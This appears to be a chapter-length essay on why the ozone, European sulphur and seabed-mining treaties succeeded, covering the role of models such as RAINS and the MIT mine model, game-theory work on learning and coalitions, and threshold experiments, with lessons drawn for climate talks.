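Governments did better on three other problems than they have on climate, where good information has not yet produced a binding carbon price for ships or a strong treaty. In 1979 negotiators settled what companies should pay for mining the deep seabed, which belongs to no country. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and in 1994 European governments agreed to large cuts in sulphur pollution. Negotiators relied on computer models in the seabed and sulphur talks. Governments signed the ozone treaty while scientists still disagreed about the most alarming evidence.

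### Ozone

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and harms crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, could destroy it. CFCs are stable enough to reach the upper atmosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then splits off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone (O₃):

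Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

Forecasts of the damage did not grow steadily more alarming. They fell sharply a few years before the treaty.

| Date | State of the science | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Untested theory | None |
| About 1980 | Forecast of 16% ozone loss | US ban on most CFC aerosols; EPA proposes wider controls |
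| 1982–83 | Forecast falls to 2–4% | EPA's plan stalls |
| 1985 | British scientists report a hole over Antarctica | Vienna Convention, with no cuts |
| September 1987 | Cause of the hole still in dispute | Montreal Protocol: halve CFCs by the end of the century |
| March 1988 | Losses of 1.7–3% already visible over the northern hemisphere | No change yet |
| June 1990 | Chlorine confirmed as the cause of the hole | London: end CFCs by 2000 |
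| November 1992 | New studies show greater damage | Copenhagen: end most CFCs by 1996 |

No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole, and when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists were still debating whether industrial chlorine or some natural process caused it. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) judges that the evidence was less compelling than the present evidence for human-caused warming. Forecasts that left out the hole also differed. According to UNEP, its director, Mostafa Tolba, was concerned that European and American delegates had left a session in Vienna with quite different predictions. In April 1987 modellers met in Würzburg, ran their models on the same assumptions and got similar results, which showed serious ozone loss if CFC use kept growing. The hole made the talks urgent, but the negotiators worked from forecasts that did not include it.

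#### Why DuPont changed its position

The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but then opposed controls for a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), who had help from DuPont officials, explain in *There's Money in the Air* why it changed course. American consumers turned against CFC aerosols from 1975, which left manufacturers with too many plants. The price of CFCs barely rose in real terms for more than ten years, and the business made little money.

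DuPont had identified possible replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s. They were likely to cost 5 to 10 times as much, so customers would buy them only if governments limited CFCs, and DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. Customers could easily have afforded the higher price. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs (invented numbers), a tenfold price rise adds $18 to its price, or less than 4%.

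In 1986 two DuPont scientists modelled the effect of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted the result, and in September the company publicly supported an international limit. It also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and wanted a treaty that would bind its European competitors.

DuPont did not yet accept that CFC use had to fall. In 1987 it told Congress that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. It backed the treaty's 50% cut partly because the likely alternative was a faster phase-out in the United States.

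#### Trade measures and the fund

The protocol had to deal with countries that might stay out and make CFCs for everyone else. Members agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. This adds a term to the signing test. A country now joins if

p × b − c − t ≥ −s

where s is what it loses in trade by staying out. The free rider in the first section's example would lose 3 by signing, so it now signs if s is at least 3. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and protecting those exports was probably one of its reasons.

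Poorer countries also needed a reason to join. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, but use was growing fast elsewhere, and China and India would not join without help. The 1987 text gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In London in 1990, richer members added a fund, initially of up to $240m over three years, to pay the extra costs of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

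#### What happened after the signing

Within weeks of the signing, scientists reported that research flights over Antarctica had linked the ozone hole to chlorine. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6% in winter. DuPont's chairman had just refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the company reversed that decision three weeks later, after the panel's findings came out.

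DuPont said that the science alone had changed its position. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, points out that the panel's findings required no particular policy, and that other companies continued to defend the 50% cut. The timing is still strong evidence that the findings prompted DuPont's decision. But DuPont could afford to act on them because it expected to sell the replacements. Exxon's scientists also made good forecasts, but Exxon had no comparable product to sell in place of oil.

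Governments then tightened the limits at meetings in London and Copenhagen. The protocol made this easy because a two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in chemicals already covered, binding every member without a new ratification. Technology also moved faster than expected. Electronics firms replaced the CFCs they used to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or switched to a process that needed no cleaning, and in 1991 an expert panel reported that members could end almost all CFC use between 1995 and 1997. Falkner gives most of the credit to such decisions by companies. The effects of science and technology are hard to separate here, since firms invested in alternatives partly because they expected the evidence to bring stricter rules.

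The protocol was less strict where companies had new investments to protect. Many replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which also damage the ozone layer, though much less. Producers argued that they needed time to recover their costs, and the 1990 text asked members only to try to end HCFC use by 2040. The US government also asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for a year longer than the company had planned, because 140 million American cars still depended on them for air conditioning.

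Every UN member state has joined the protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by the 2060s over Antarctica.

### Sulphur

Power stations that burn coal and oil release sulphur dioxide, which can travel hundreds of kilometres and fall as acid rain. In the 1970s Norway and Sweden complained that foreign sulphur was killing the fish in their lakes, while Britain and West Germany resisted controls. West Germany began to support controls in 1982 because of reports that its own forests were dying. Later research found that those reports had exaggerated the damage.

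In 1985, 21 governments agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount of sulphur crossing their borders, by at least 30% from the 1980 level by 1993. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they chose this flat rate without an integrated model. Every member complied, but critics objected that equal percentages had little to do with protecting nature, because a tonne of sulphur does far less harm on chalk than on thin Scandinavian soil.

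#### How RAINS worked

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, had begun work on a better method in the early 1980s. Its RAINS model started with each country's fuel use and calculated the sulphur emissions. Results from a weather model then showed where the sulphur would land:

D_j = Σ a_ij × E_i + b_j

D_j is the sulphur that falls on area j in a year, E_i is country i's emissions, a_ij is the share of those emissions that lands on area j, and b_j is sulphur from other sources. The areas were squares 150 km across.

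The model compared this deposition with the area's critical load. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the highest yearly deposition that is unlikely to harm ecosystems in the long term. Finally, RAINS listed ways each country could cut its emissions, such as burning low-sulphur fuel or fitting chimneys with scrubbers, and the cost of each.

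Negotiators could use RAINS to test a plan, or they could set an environmental goal and let the computer search for the cheapest way to reach it:

minimise Σ C_i(E_i), subject to D_j ≤ target_j for every area

C_i is country i's cost of keeping its emissions down to E_i.

An example with invented numbers shows why the cheapest plan can differ from a flat rate. Two countries each emit 100 units of sulphur. A lake district receives 30% of country A's sulphur and 10% of country B's, or 40 units in all, and the target is 28. Each unit cut costs $1.5m in A and $1m in B. If both countries cut by 30%, the lakes reach the target at a cost of $75m. If A alone cuts by 40%, they reach it for $60m. Cutting only in A is cheaper, despite the higher cost per unit, because so little of B's sulphur reaches the lakes. But A would pay $60m instead of $45m, and B would pay nothing, so A has a reason to prefer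 the flat rate even though it costs more in total.

#### What governments accepted

Even the best technology could not bring all of Europe below its critical loads, so the negotiators looked for a partial goal. They tried several in the RAINS model and settled on closing 60% of the gap between existing deposition and the critical load. If an area received 10 units and could tolerate 4, its target was 6.4. RAINS then calculated the national cuts that would meet these targets by 2000 at the lowest cost.

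Governments used the list as a starting point. The table shows some of the cuts they accepted in the Oslo protocol of June 1994, as percentages of 1980 emissions.

| Country | By 2000 | By 2005 | By 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83% | 87% | – |
| Sweden | 80% | – | – |
| France | 74% | 77% | 78% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Poland | 37% | 47% | 66% |
| Spain | 35% | – | – |

Britain had the most obvious shortfall. Under the 60% scenario, it would have had to cut emissions by about 79% by 2000, but it agreed to cut them by only 50% by then and by 80% by 2010. Together, the countries' pledges for 2000 fell short of the 60% goal. The model gave governments a common way to decide who should cut more, but they still bargained over how much and how soon. Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta argued in 2003 that most countries had agreed to cut little more than they would have out of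 self-interest.

Britain's later record supports the optimists about delay, because the cost of limiting sulphur emissions fell while it waited. By 2000 its emissions had fallen by about three-quarters from 1980, far more than it had promised and close to the model's figure. Electricity companies had replaced coal with cheap natural gas, mainly to save money.

#### Why negotiators trusted the model

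IIASA's *The RAINS Model* calls RAINS the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement, and says it kept negotiators from getting lost in scientific detail. IIASA was describing its own product, but the protocol's design supports the claim that the model mattered, because governments accepted very different percentage cuts instead of a single rate.

Several things made the model easy to accept. Scientific bodies from both sides of the Cold War had founded IIASA, so neither side could dismiss it as a tool of the other. According to UNECE (2019), the UN body that hosted the talks, work on the model encouraged scientists in East and West to collaborate. Governments supplied much of the data and drew the maps of critical loads for their own territory. A joint monitoring network had measured sulphur across Europe since the late 1970s, so delegates could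 compare the model's calculations with actual deposition. Schöpp and other RAINS developers add that rival models also showed flat rates to be inferior.

### Seabed mining

In parts of the Pacific, the deep ocean floor is covered with nodules, small lumps of manganese and iron oxides that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. During the UN talks on the law of the sea from 1973 to 1982, developing countries would accept the rest of the treaty only if it settled who would profit from these metals. An international authority was to license the mining and share out the income. But nobody had built a commercial mine, so nobody knew how much income there would be.

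Developing countries expected large profits from seabed mining and asked for high payments, while the countries with mining companies expected modest profits and wanted low payments. Ambassador Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the group on financial terms, had no way to compare their proposals.

Lance Antrim, who helped create the model that filled this gap, tells its history in a volume edited by Nyhart (1985), *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution*. The model grew out of his graduate thesis at MIT on how regulation would affect a company's decision to mine. At first, each calculation was done by hand and took more than a day. The US ocean agency NOAA paid MIT to put the model on a computer, asked mining experts to criticise it, and published the revised version in March 1978.

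The model broke an imaginary mine into prospecting, mining, shipping and metal processing, and estimated the cost of each from similar equipment in other industries. The user chose the metal prices, taxes and payments to the authority. The model then calculated the internal rate of return, which is the r that satisfies

Σ (income_t − costs_t) / (1 + r)^t = 0

where t is the year. If a company spends $100m now and receives $150m in three years, r is about 14.5%. Companies invest when this figure is high enough to justify the risk.

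#### How the model changed positions

Koh and the head of the American delegation, Elliot Richardson, arranged for other delegations to use the model. Church groups held a Saturday workshop away from UN premises, where the MIT team answered questions all day. Representatives of European mining companies attacked the model, and their attacks helped convince developing countries that an American model was not biased against them. Jens Evensen, a Norwegian diplomat whom developing countries respected, asked the team to test his proposal. The team had already done so, and he said he would revise it in light of the results.

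James Sebenius (1982) argues in *The computer as mediator* that a model negotiators regard as independent can help them learn, find gains for both sides, and leave a fixed position without seeming to give in to an opponent. He was well placed to see this, as an official in the American delegation's financial talks and later a consultant to the MIT team. But he and Antrim both helped to produce the success they describe, so their accounts may overstate the model's part in it.

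The joint gains came from two differences between the sides. Developing countries wanted a large total and cared little when the money came, while companies needed their income early to recover their investment. At a discount rate of 15%, a payment of $100m in year 5 costs a company about $50m in present value. A payment of $400m in year 20 costs it about $24m, so larger, later payments could suit both sides.

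The sides also expected different profits. If payments rise steeply with profit, a government that expects high profits also expects a large income, and a company that fears low profits expects to pay little. Neither has to persuade the other about future profits. American analysts used the model to show that an earlier draft did the opposite, placing the heaviest burden on the least profitable mines.

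Two former members of the MIT team ran a compact version on an Apple II computer in New York. Koh's staff used it to try out scores of possible compromises in private. The compromise he recommended in August 1979 charged a royalty of 2% of revenue plus 35–50% of mining profit. Once the company had recovered its investment with interest, these rates rose to 4% and 40–70%. MIT's final tests covered six imaginary mines, three of which appear below, with money in 1976 dollars.

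| Mine | Return before payments | Return after payments | Total paid to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least profitable | 7.0% | 6.1% | $258m |
| Moderately profitable | 15.4% | 13.8% | $574m |
| Most profitable | 26.6% | 23.9% | $1,964m |

The best mine would pay more than seven times as much as the worst, but its payments would be a slightly smaller share of its return (10%, compared with 13% for the worst).

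Some delegates disliked the procedure. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the wider seabed committee, complained that fictitious data had reduced diplomats to "mere spectators" at a contest among experts.

#### The treaty and its renegotiation

The financial terms stayed unchanged for the rest of the talks, but they did not bring the United States into the treaty. After taking office in 1981, President Reagan ordered a review, which produced a long list of objections to the draft. Antrim writes that the payments were not among them. The administration objected to limits on production, compulsory transfers of technology, and voting rules that did not protect American interests. It also opposed the Enterprise, a mining company that the authority would run. Northcutt Ely, a lawyer whose clients included a mining consortium, called this body "blatantly biased" because Western countries would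 pay for it and developing countries would control it.

The United States voted against the convention in 1982, and most other industrialised countries stayed out too. Metal prices had fallen and the expected mining boom never came. In 1994 governments adopted a new agreement that removed most of what the Americans had opposed. It also replaced the detailed payment terms with general principles, so no company ever paid the rates that Koh's group had worked out. Most of the world then joined, but the US Senate has still not approved the treaty.

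Sebenius had warned that models may be irrelevant where basic values or ideologies clash. Negotiators used the model to settle how to divide the proceeds, but calculating rates of return could not resolve whether an international body should control the seabed.

The authority later commissioned a second MIT model to help it set new payments. A briefing note by the International Seabed Authority (2022) takes three options for the payment system from this work. Some stakeholders objected that the model assumed cobalt and nickel prices well above current levels, according to DSM Observer's *Negotiations continue over the Financial Model* (2020). These metals make up more than half of some contractors' expected revenue, so overestimating their prices could lead to payments that contractors could not afford. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that the authority's council was still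 divided in March 2026 over financial incentives and extra royalties for environmental damage. Unlike the first MIT model, the second has not brought agreement on the same question. Contractors now have licences and business plans, and governments have added environmental costs to the dispute.

### Testing the explanations

Three treaties that people remember as successes cannot prove a general rule, but they can rule out some simple ones.

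Agreement is possible without a neutral model. The ozone negotiators had no shared model of costs, and their forecasts did not predict the largest loss of ozone ever observed. In the United States, a federal programme spent about $500m on acid rain research in the 1980s, but Congress passed sulphur limits in 1990, before the final assessment came out. Agreement did not require a small number of countries either, since around 150 took part in the seabed talks. It may have helped that a few experts around Koh did the detailed bargaining in those talks, and that half a dozen companies dominated the CFC market.

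Small stakes help explain the ozone and sulphur treaties, but companies' ability to survive the limits mattered more. CFCs brought in about 2% of revenue at DuPont and 0.5% at Hoechst, the largest German producer, yet DuPont fought hard for that business for a decade. The coal industry behind the sulphur dispute was much bigger. But a chemical company could sell a different coolant, and a coal power station could fit a scrubber or buy cleaner coal. Both could usually pass on the cost, because customers still wanted cold food and electricity.

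National self-interest mattered too. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* compares estimates of what each treaty was worth to the United States. Halving CFCs would have cost the country about $21bn and brought it benefits of around $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. Even acting alone, it would have gained over $1 trillion. Kyoto would have cost it $325bn for a benefit of $12bn. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in 1988, nine years before its unanimous vote against a Kyoto-style treaty.

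Side payments made the ozone treaty global, but they came three years after the first cuts. The sulphur protocol had no comparable fund, and reluctant countries got weaker or later targets. In the seabed talks, countries were bargaining over the payments themselves.

The seabed case also tests whether it is easier to agree on rules before an industry exists. Delegates in 1979 did not know which company would find the best site or what metals would sell for, so they argued about general terms, and all of them could use the model. Their successors, who have actual contractors to consider, have found agreement harder. Countries likewise phased out HCFCs slowly because companies had only recently invested in them. These cases are some of the best evidence that waiting makes agreement harder. But a change of government in one powerful country was enough to undo the early agreement on seabed payments.

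### What the climate talks lacked

Climate negotiators had stronger science than the ozone negotiators, but few of their other advantages. In the 1990s there was no cheap replacement for fossil fuels, and fossil fuel companies had little prospect of dominating the market for one. Oil producers also cannot keep their business by filtering out emissions, unless carbon capture becomes far cheaper. Maxwell and Briscoe add that the costs of preventing climate change fall on particular industries, while the benefits are widely spread.

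Trade measures are also harder to apply for climate. Customs officers can look for CFCs in a short list of products, but nearly everything takes energy to make. Policy Exchange, a British think tank, argued in *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) that Kyoto-style targets lacked credible enforcement, and recommended Montreal as a model. The EU's carbon border charge is a step towards that model, and was one of the issues that divided governments in Antalya. Scale is a problem for side payments, since the $100bn a year promised in climate finance was more than a thousand times the ozone fund's first yearly budget.

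Climate negotiators had models, but they used none of them the way earlier negotiators had used RAINS and the MIT model. DICE and C-ROADS could not estimate what a proposal would cost each government. More detailed models could, but governments never agreed to base negotiations on their results. RAINS became useful once European governments wanted to divide up a cut in sulphur emissions, whereas climate negotiators were still arguing about whether developing countries should accept binding cuts at all.

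The way governments set up the talks made this harder. *Sebenius on climate change* (2011) quotes a 1991 article in which Sebenius blamed the length of the seabed talks on near-universal participation, consensus, a comprehensive agenda and the search for a single package deal. He warned that climate talks with the same features could take just as long. Governments adopted at least near-universal participation and consensus for the climate talks. The ozone treaty, by contrast, began with 24 countries and the European Community and allowed members to tighten it later by vote.

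Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator in Montreal, argues that the ozone treaty was not easily won and has lessons for climate policy. In *Contrasting Approaches* (1999), he accepts that climate change is more complicated but denies that this alone explains the stalemate. A later agreement supports him. Many companies had replaced CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. *Building an Effective Climate Regime* describes how American negotiators had to choose between the climate talks and the ozone treaty when pursuing cuts in such a gas. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. The US Senate approved the change in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with the support of American chemical companies that made substitutes for HFCs.

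## When information helps or hurts agreement: game theory and experiments

The seabed talks suggest that rules are easier to agree on before anyone knows who will profit from them. Some economic models based on game theory also imply that governments should sign a treaty before they know much about its effects. In laboratory experiments, however, groups cooperate far better when they know exactly how much they must do to avoid a disaster.

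### The veil of uncertainty

Suppose two countries are considering a treaty that costs each 3. One country will gain 10 from it and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one that gains. Before they learn which it is, each expects a net gain of 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2, so both sign.

| | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before they know who gains | +2 expected | +2 expected | +4 |
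| After they learn that A gains | +7 | −3 | +4 |
| After they learn, if A pays B 5 | +2 | +2 | +4 |

Once they know, B refuses, even though the treaty's total value is unchanged. Any payment from A to B of more than 3 and less than 7 restores the deal.

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan used the phrase "veil of uncertainty" in 1985 to explain how people can agree on a constitution. Someone who cannot tell where they will end up in society has reason to choose rules acceptable from any position. The political scientist Oran Young later applied the idea to environmental treaties. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, finds both accounts persuasive but notes that neither included a formal model.

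The example depends on uncertainty about who will gain. Information can help agreement when countries are instead unsure whether anyone will gain. Suppose the treaty costs each country 6, and both will gain 10 if a certain harm is real and nothing if it is not, again with equal odds. Before they know, each expects −1 and refuses. If they learn that the harm is real, each expects +4 and signs. If they learn that it is not, they correctly refuse.

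The history of public health supports this second case. The economist Richard Cooper studied international agreements on contagious disease and concluded in 1989 that countries rarely cooperated until they largely agreed on whether the proposed measures would work. Climate research provides both kinds of information, because a model that projects the total damage usually also shows which regions suffer most.

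Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that not knowing who will gain can also block a good reform. Suppose five provinces vote on a reform by simple majority. Two know they will gain 5. Of the other three, one will gain 5 and two will lose 4, but nobody knows which. Each of the three therefore expects to lose 1 and votes no, so the reform fails three to two. If everyone had known who would gain, the reform would have passed three to two, and the five provinces together would have gained 7.

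### Self-enforcing agreements and stable coalitions

No court can force a country to stay in a treaty. Economists therefore look for self-enforcing agreements, which countries join and uphold because doing so serves their own interests. The signatories form a coalition, which is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

Kolstad's model shows how hard this test is to pass. Each of N identical countries either pollutes or does not, and its payoff is

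q − γ × Q

where q is 1 if the country pollutes and 0 if it does not, Q is the number of countries that pollute, and γ is the harm that each polluter does to every country. If γ is 0.3, a country that pollutes gains 1 and suffers only 0.3 of the harm it causes, so on its own it pollutes. With ten countries, everyone then ends up with 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2, whereas everyone would have 0 if nobody polluted.

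Treaty members decide together and count the harm they do to one another. With n members, one member's pollution harms the group by n × 0.3, so polluting stops being worthwhile once there are four members. If four countries join, six still pollute, and each member gets −1.8. If one of the four leaves, the other three start polluting and everyone gets −2, so nobody leaves. A fifth member would get −1.5 by staying but −0.8 by leaving, because the other four would continue without it. The stable coalition therefore has four members, even though all ten countries would be better off if everyone joined.

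In general, the stable coalition is the smallest whole number of countries above 1/γ, where γ is the harm per polluter, so more serious problems produce smaller coalitions. With mild harm of 0.15, seven of the ten countries join, but with severe harm of 0.55, only two do. Kolstad calls this a well-known "though depressing" result.

#### What happens when countries learn

In 1998 Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin modelled three countries negotiating a treaty either before or after learning who would benefit. A treaty among all three was stable if they negotiated before, when the countries looked identical, but one or more could have a reason to leave if they negotiated afterwards. Two-country models by Carsten Helm (1998) and Kolstad (2005) also supported negotiating before countries learn who would benefit.

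Kolstad and Alistair Ulph (2008) then studied uncertainty about a harm that is the same for every country. They compared three situations. With no learning, countries never find out how severe the harm is. With full learning, they find out before deciding whether to join. With partial learning, they find out after joining but before deciding how much to emit.

The table applies the model above to these situations, with harm equally likely to be mild (0.15) or severe (0.55). The last column gives the ten countries' total expected loss compared with a world in which nobody pollutes.

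| | Members if harm is mild | Members if harm is severe | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | – | – | 25.0 |
| No learning | 3 | 3 | 17.5 |
| Full learning | 7 | 2 | 18.75 |
| Partial learning | 2, who still pollute | 2 | 20.5 |

With full learning, the treaty has 4.5 members on average, compared with three when countries never learn. The result is still worse, because the large coalition forms when it is least needed and almost every country stays out when the harm is severe. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of whether information has helped.

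Kolstad and Ulph found that no learning gave the best expected result in most versions of their model. They reached broadly similar conclusions in 2011, when they let the harm differ between countries. But partial learning can sometimes help. If the chance of severe harm in the example falls from 50% to 5%, partial learning can support a coalition of seven countries, with an expected loss of 2.1, compared with 2.8 under no learning and 3.2 under full learning. A coalition of two would also be stable under partial learning, so the lower loss depends on the coalition of seven forming instead.

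### The reply by Finus and Pintassilgo

In *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) accept that learning can make a treaty worse but argue that the conditions for this are "rather an exception than the rule". They distinguish three effects of learning.

Better information lets countries match their emissions cuts to the actual harm (the information effect). This always helps if every country has joined the agreement, because they then choose their cuts jointly.

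The strategic effect arises when some countries act on their own. Suppose two countries have no treaty and a cut of size a costs a²/2, so each cuts by an amount equal to its own benefit per unit. Before they learn their own benefits, each expects a benefit of 1, so each cuts by 1, at a total cost of 1. If they learn that one country's benefit is 2 and the other's is 0, the first cuts by 2 and the second does nothing. The total cut is still 2, but it now costs 2, because each extra unit costs a country more than the last and one country makes the whole cut.

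The opening example shows the distributional effect, in which a country that learns it will gain little stays out. Finus and Pintassilgo also find that when countries are uncertain only about who gains, full learning leaves only small coalitions stable and does worse than no learning.

#### Transfers as the remedy

Their solution is to share the gains according to what each member could get by leaving. A member's outside earnings are what it would earn if it alone left and benefited from the others' cuts for free. If the members' total earnings inside the treaty are at least as large as the sum of their outside earnings, the treaty can pay every member its outside earnings plus a share of any surplus.

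For example, suppose three members of a treaty earn 12 together and could get 2, 3 and 5 by leaving. Those outside earnings add up to 10, so the treaty can match them and still have 2 left to divide. If the members could instead get 3, 4 and 6, the total would be 13, and no way of dividing 12 would keep all three.

Finus and Pintassilgo find that, with transfers of this kind, differences between countries can produce larger and more effective treaties. Countries with much to gain can pay those with little to gain, so learning which countries are in each group no longer threatens agreement and can help it.

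Governments can also agree on the payment before they know who will win. In the two-country example, they could sign a treaty under which the winner pays the loser 5. Each country is then sure of +2. The winner will be tempted to keep the money, but it has a reason to pay if the loser can respond by leaving the treaty, because without the treaty the winner gets nothing.

The remedy would be hard for real governments to adopt. The model assumes that all countries have the same expectations about costs and benefits, and it leaves out disputes over which model is right. Under the scheme, a country receives more if it would do well outside the treaty, so it has a reason to exaggerate those prospects. Finus and Pintassilgo have shown that learning need not damage a treaty, but their result depends on the kind of payments that climate negotiators have found hard to agree on.

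#### Countries that fear risk

The models so far assume that countries care only about the average outcome. Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements with Uncertainty, Learning and Risk Aversion*, dropped this assumption. They measured the value of an uncertain outcome as

expected payoff − α × standard deviation

where α is the strength of a country's dislike of risk. In the two-country example, the payoffs of +7 and −3 average 2 and have a standard deviation of 5. A country with an α above 0.4 would refuse to sign even behind the veil. It would sign if the treaty included the payment of 5, which removes the risk.

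Learning could then improve the treaty if countries' fear of risk was below a threshold, but it made things worse above that threshold. This is because a country that fears severe harm enough will cut its pollution even without a treaty, and learning how severe the harm is removes the fear that made it act. In the ten-country example, countries cut pollution without a treaty when α exceeds 3.25.

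The three economists later repeated the analysis with expected utility, the more standard way to describe choices under risk. This time, full learning gave the best result in most cases when countries were strongly averse to risk. They suggested that this might help explain why a substantial climate agreement took so long, since cautious governments had a reason to wait for better information. The results changed even though the two versions differed only in how they modeled countries' attitudes to risk, so these models cannot predict whether better forecasts would help a particular negotiation.

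In these models, cutting emissions also costs the same whether countries act early or late, whereas the signing test allows for changes in cost.

### Experiments with a threshold

Experiments can test how people behave when everyone faces the same danger and only the threshold for avoiding it is uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had 500 students at the University of Magdeburg play in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought paid every player €0.05. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, each player lost €15. Players first announced a group target and a personal pledge, both nonbinding, and then decided once how many chips to buy.

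In one version of the game, the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the other four, after everyone had chosen, a computer drew the threshold at random from a range centred on 150.

The theory predicts that cooperation will break down when the range becomes too wide. An expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip inside it raises the chance of safety by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to a player who stands to lose €15. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75. A selfish player won't buy the chip if the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips, even though the group would still gain from the purchase.

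| Threshold | What one more chip is worth to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results changed sharply at the predicted point. The figure of four groups for the narrowest range understates how well the groups did there, because the other six still had at least a 30% chance of safety. Players mostly kept their promises when doing so was in their interest, and fewer did as the range widened.

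The information people need is therefore quite specific. In an earlier experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not change behaviour, but uncertainty about the threshold's location caused cooperation to collapse. In a separate study, groups facing an uncertain threshold still did more than groups facing no threshold. Telling governments that a tipping point exists may therefore help a little, but showing them where it lies could help far more.

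Climate science is a long way from that precision. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets tipped in the past when atmospheric carbon dioxide was between 350 and 550 parts per million. The concentration has already passed 420. When the range is that wide, they argue, fear of the threshold does not deter free riders, and a treaty needs other means of enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

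### Warnings that arrive during the game

Real governments would receive better information only after years of acting without it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this situation in a peer-reviewed study, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, who played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each round. If the fund was below a threshold at the end, all players lost 90% of the money they had left.

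Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uninformed groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. There were ten groups of each kind.

| What groups knew | Average fund | Groups that reached $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% | 90% |
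| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half, while the wide one had no reliable effect. The incentives help explain why. Suppose the fund is heading for $120 and a player has $20 left, of which $18 is at risk. Under the narrow warning, contributing another dollar raises the chance of safety by 1/24, which is worth $0.75 to the player. Keeping that dollar is worth only $0.55 on average, because the player has an even chance of losing 90% of it, so the player does better to contribute. Under the wide warning, contributing the dollar is worth only $0.25, so the player does better to keep it.

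The evidence that the narrow warning prevented disaster is weaker. With ten groups of each kind, the rise from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant and could be chance. Most groups also stopped at the middle of the range. Another $2 from each player would have taken a typical group to $132 and guaranteed safety, but only two of the ten groups got that far.

#### A threshold closer than expected

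A warning can also bring bad news. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a 2026 manuscript by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a similar game with 750 people recruited online. It names no journal and shows no sign of having passed peer review, so its findings are provisional.

Groups of five played ten rounds, and each player started with 40 tokens. The groups that later received a warning at first believed the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, some of these groups learned that it lay between 135 and 165, and the others learned that it lay between 145 and 155. They now had to contribute about 150 tokens instead of about 100.

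Both warnings led players to contribute much more in the second half. But only 28% of groups reached 150 tokens after the less precise warning, and 36% after the more precise one. Among groups that had faced an uncertain threshold of 100–200 from the start, 28% reached 150, so neither warning gave a reliable advantage. Time was part of the problem, because a group that had contributed 50 tokens by halfway could reach 150 only if every player gave the maximum in every remaining round.

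The warnings may have helped groups reach the original, easier goal. Without a warning, 80% of groups contributed at least 100 tokens, compared with 100% of groups after the more precise warning. The difference was borderline statistically significant. The manuscript gives 90% for the less precise warning, which is impossible with 25 groups. The significance test it reports would fit 24 groups, or 96%.

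The most important result came from groups that received no warning because they knew the exact threshold from the start. All of them succeeded when the threshold was 100 tokens, but only 64% did when it was 150. Hurlstone and colleagues believe this is the first experimental evidence that certainty may not be enough when the required contribution is high.

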